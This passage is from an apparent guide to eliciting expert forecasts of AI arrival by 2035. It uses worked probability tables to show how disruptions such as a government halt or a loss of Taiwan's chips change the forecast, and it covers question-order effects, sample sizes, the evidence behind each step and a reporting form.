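| A disrupting event comes first | 5 | 15 |

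Preventing disruptions would not change the 80 futures in the first row. The 5 futures that got AI despite a disruption would presumably still get it, and some or all of the other 15 might also get it by the deadline. The stable-world forecast should therefore be between 53% and 68%. If the expert answers 75% in step 9, that is another mismatch to discuss.

If AI and disruptions are unrelated and each has a constant chance per year, the stable-world forecast is about 55%. It could be higher if disruptions tend to happen when AI is close. An expert who thinks that, without the disruptions, AI would have arrived by the deadline in 12 of the 20 disrupted futures should answer 60%.

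### If fast AI progress makes disruption more likely

An expert may think that rapid progress would provoke a government halt or a war over chips. To find out, the interviewer can ask how likely a disruption is if AI progress is faster than the expert's median forecast, and how likely it is if progress is slower. Suppose the expert considers faster and slower progress equally likely and gives these answers.

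| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| A disrupting event comes first | 30% | 10% |
| AI by the end of 2035 if none comes first | 90% | 30% |
| AI by the end of 2035 if one comes first | 40% | 10% |
| AI by the end of 2035, counting every future | 75% | 28% |

The averages of the first three rows are 20%, 60% and 25%, as in the original example, but the forecast falls from 53% to 51.5% because disruptions are more likely in the futures where they reduce the chance of AI the most. Even if all disruptions happened in the fast case, with a 40% chance there, the forecast would fall only to 50%.

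The correct conditional answers also change. Most futures without a disruption now have slow progress, so the probability of AI in them falls from 60% to about 56%. In the disrupted futures, it rises from 25% to 32.5%. The original formula gives the right total with these figures, but the wrong total if the expert assumes average AI progress in both cases.

The link matters more when the expert updates on news. Suppose a breakthrough persuades the expert that fast progress is 80% likely. The chance of a disruption should then rise from 20% to 26%, and the AI forecast should rise to about 66%. An expert who raised the chance of fast progress but left the chance of a disruption at 20% would forecast 69%.

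### Why half the experts should get the parts first

A person's first answer can influence the ones that follow. O'Hagan asked people on training courses how likely it was that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and how likely that it had counted more than 2 million. About 90 people answered the questions in each order. On average, those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities for both.

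An expert who has just said 60% might similarly choose parts that combine to about 60%, which would hide that they had forgotten disruptions. But if the expert starts with the parts, the list will influence their direct answer. An organiser can measure the effect of the order by randomly assigning half the experts to do steps 4 to 6 before step 3.

If the direct answers average 60% among those asked for the whole first and 53% among those asked for the parts first, thinking about the parts lowered forecasts by 7 percentage points. That difference would be direct evidence on whether people leave disruptions out of AI timelines, which the AI Impacts surveys can't provide. It wouldn't show whether thinking about the parts reminded people of real risks or made those risks seem too large.

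The comparison needs many people because AI forecasts vary widely. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, the organiser needs almost 300 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point difference. AI Impacts could run such a test in one of its large surveys. A panel of eight experts is too small for it, so the organiser should concentrate on the mismatches within each person's answers.

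### Which steps have evidence behind them

Researchers have tested some parts of this procedure on other topics, mostly with questions that resolved within months or a few years. The full sequence is a proposal, and applying it to AI timelines is an extrapolation from those studies.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Using several experts, with private answers before and after discussion | Tested in the IDEA studies |
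| Checking definitions with an imagined clairvoyant | Established practice in decision analysis |
| Listing load-bearing assumptions | Established practice in planning; its use on forecasts is an inference |
| Asking for the whole before naming disruptions | Inference from experiments on anchoring and prompting |
| Asking for AI with and without a disruption | SHELF practice, with one detailed case; little research on which wording works best |
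| Combining the parts | Exact arithmetic, if the answers are true conditional probabilities |
| Showing the expert a mismatch | Inference; it makes answers more consistent but not necessarily more accurate |
| Randomising the order | Standard experimental method |

### Reporting the results

A report should keep the expert's first answers as well as the revised ones, so readers can see what the procedure changed. The form below continues the example with illustrative answers.

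| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Milestone, deadline and definition of a disrupting event | Full wording, as shown to the expert |
| Order of questions | Whole first |
| Unconditional forecast, first answer | 60% |
| Chance that a disrupting event comes first | 20% |
| AI without a disruption, and with one | 60% and 25% |
| Forecast combined from the parts | 53% |
| Unconditional forecast, after review | 53% |
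| Stable-world forecast | 58% |
| Reason for any change | Had not considered a blockade of Taiwan |
| Most likely first disruptions | Loss of Taiwan's chips, 10%, three-year delay; government halt, 6%, two-year delay; anything else, 4% |

The organiser of a panel should combine each expert's parts before taking a median, to avoid the problem with LEAP's two medians. Hanea and colleagues cite research suggesting that five to 12 experts are enough for a fairly stable average. They also note an argument against averaging when experts belong to schools of thought with very different answers, as AI forecasters often do.

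Adamczewski recommends showing how far experts disagree and giving at least two points on the curve instead of a single median date. In Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the middle half of experts gave a 1% to 60% chance that AI could automate all tasks or occupations by 2048. An organiser could follow this advice by running the sequence for both 2035 and 2050 and reporting the median and the middle half of the answers for each forecast. The 2050 questions need their own estimate of disruption because the extra 15 years leave more time for a war to happen and for AI development to recover from it.
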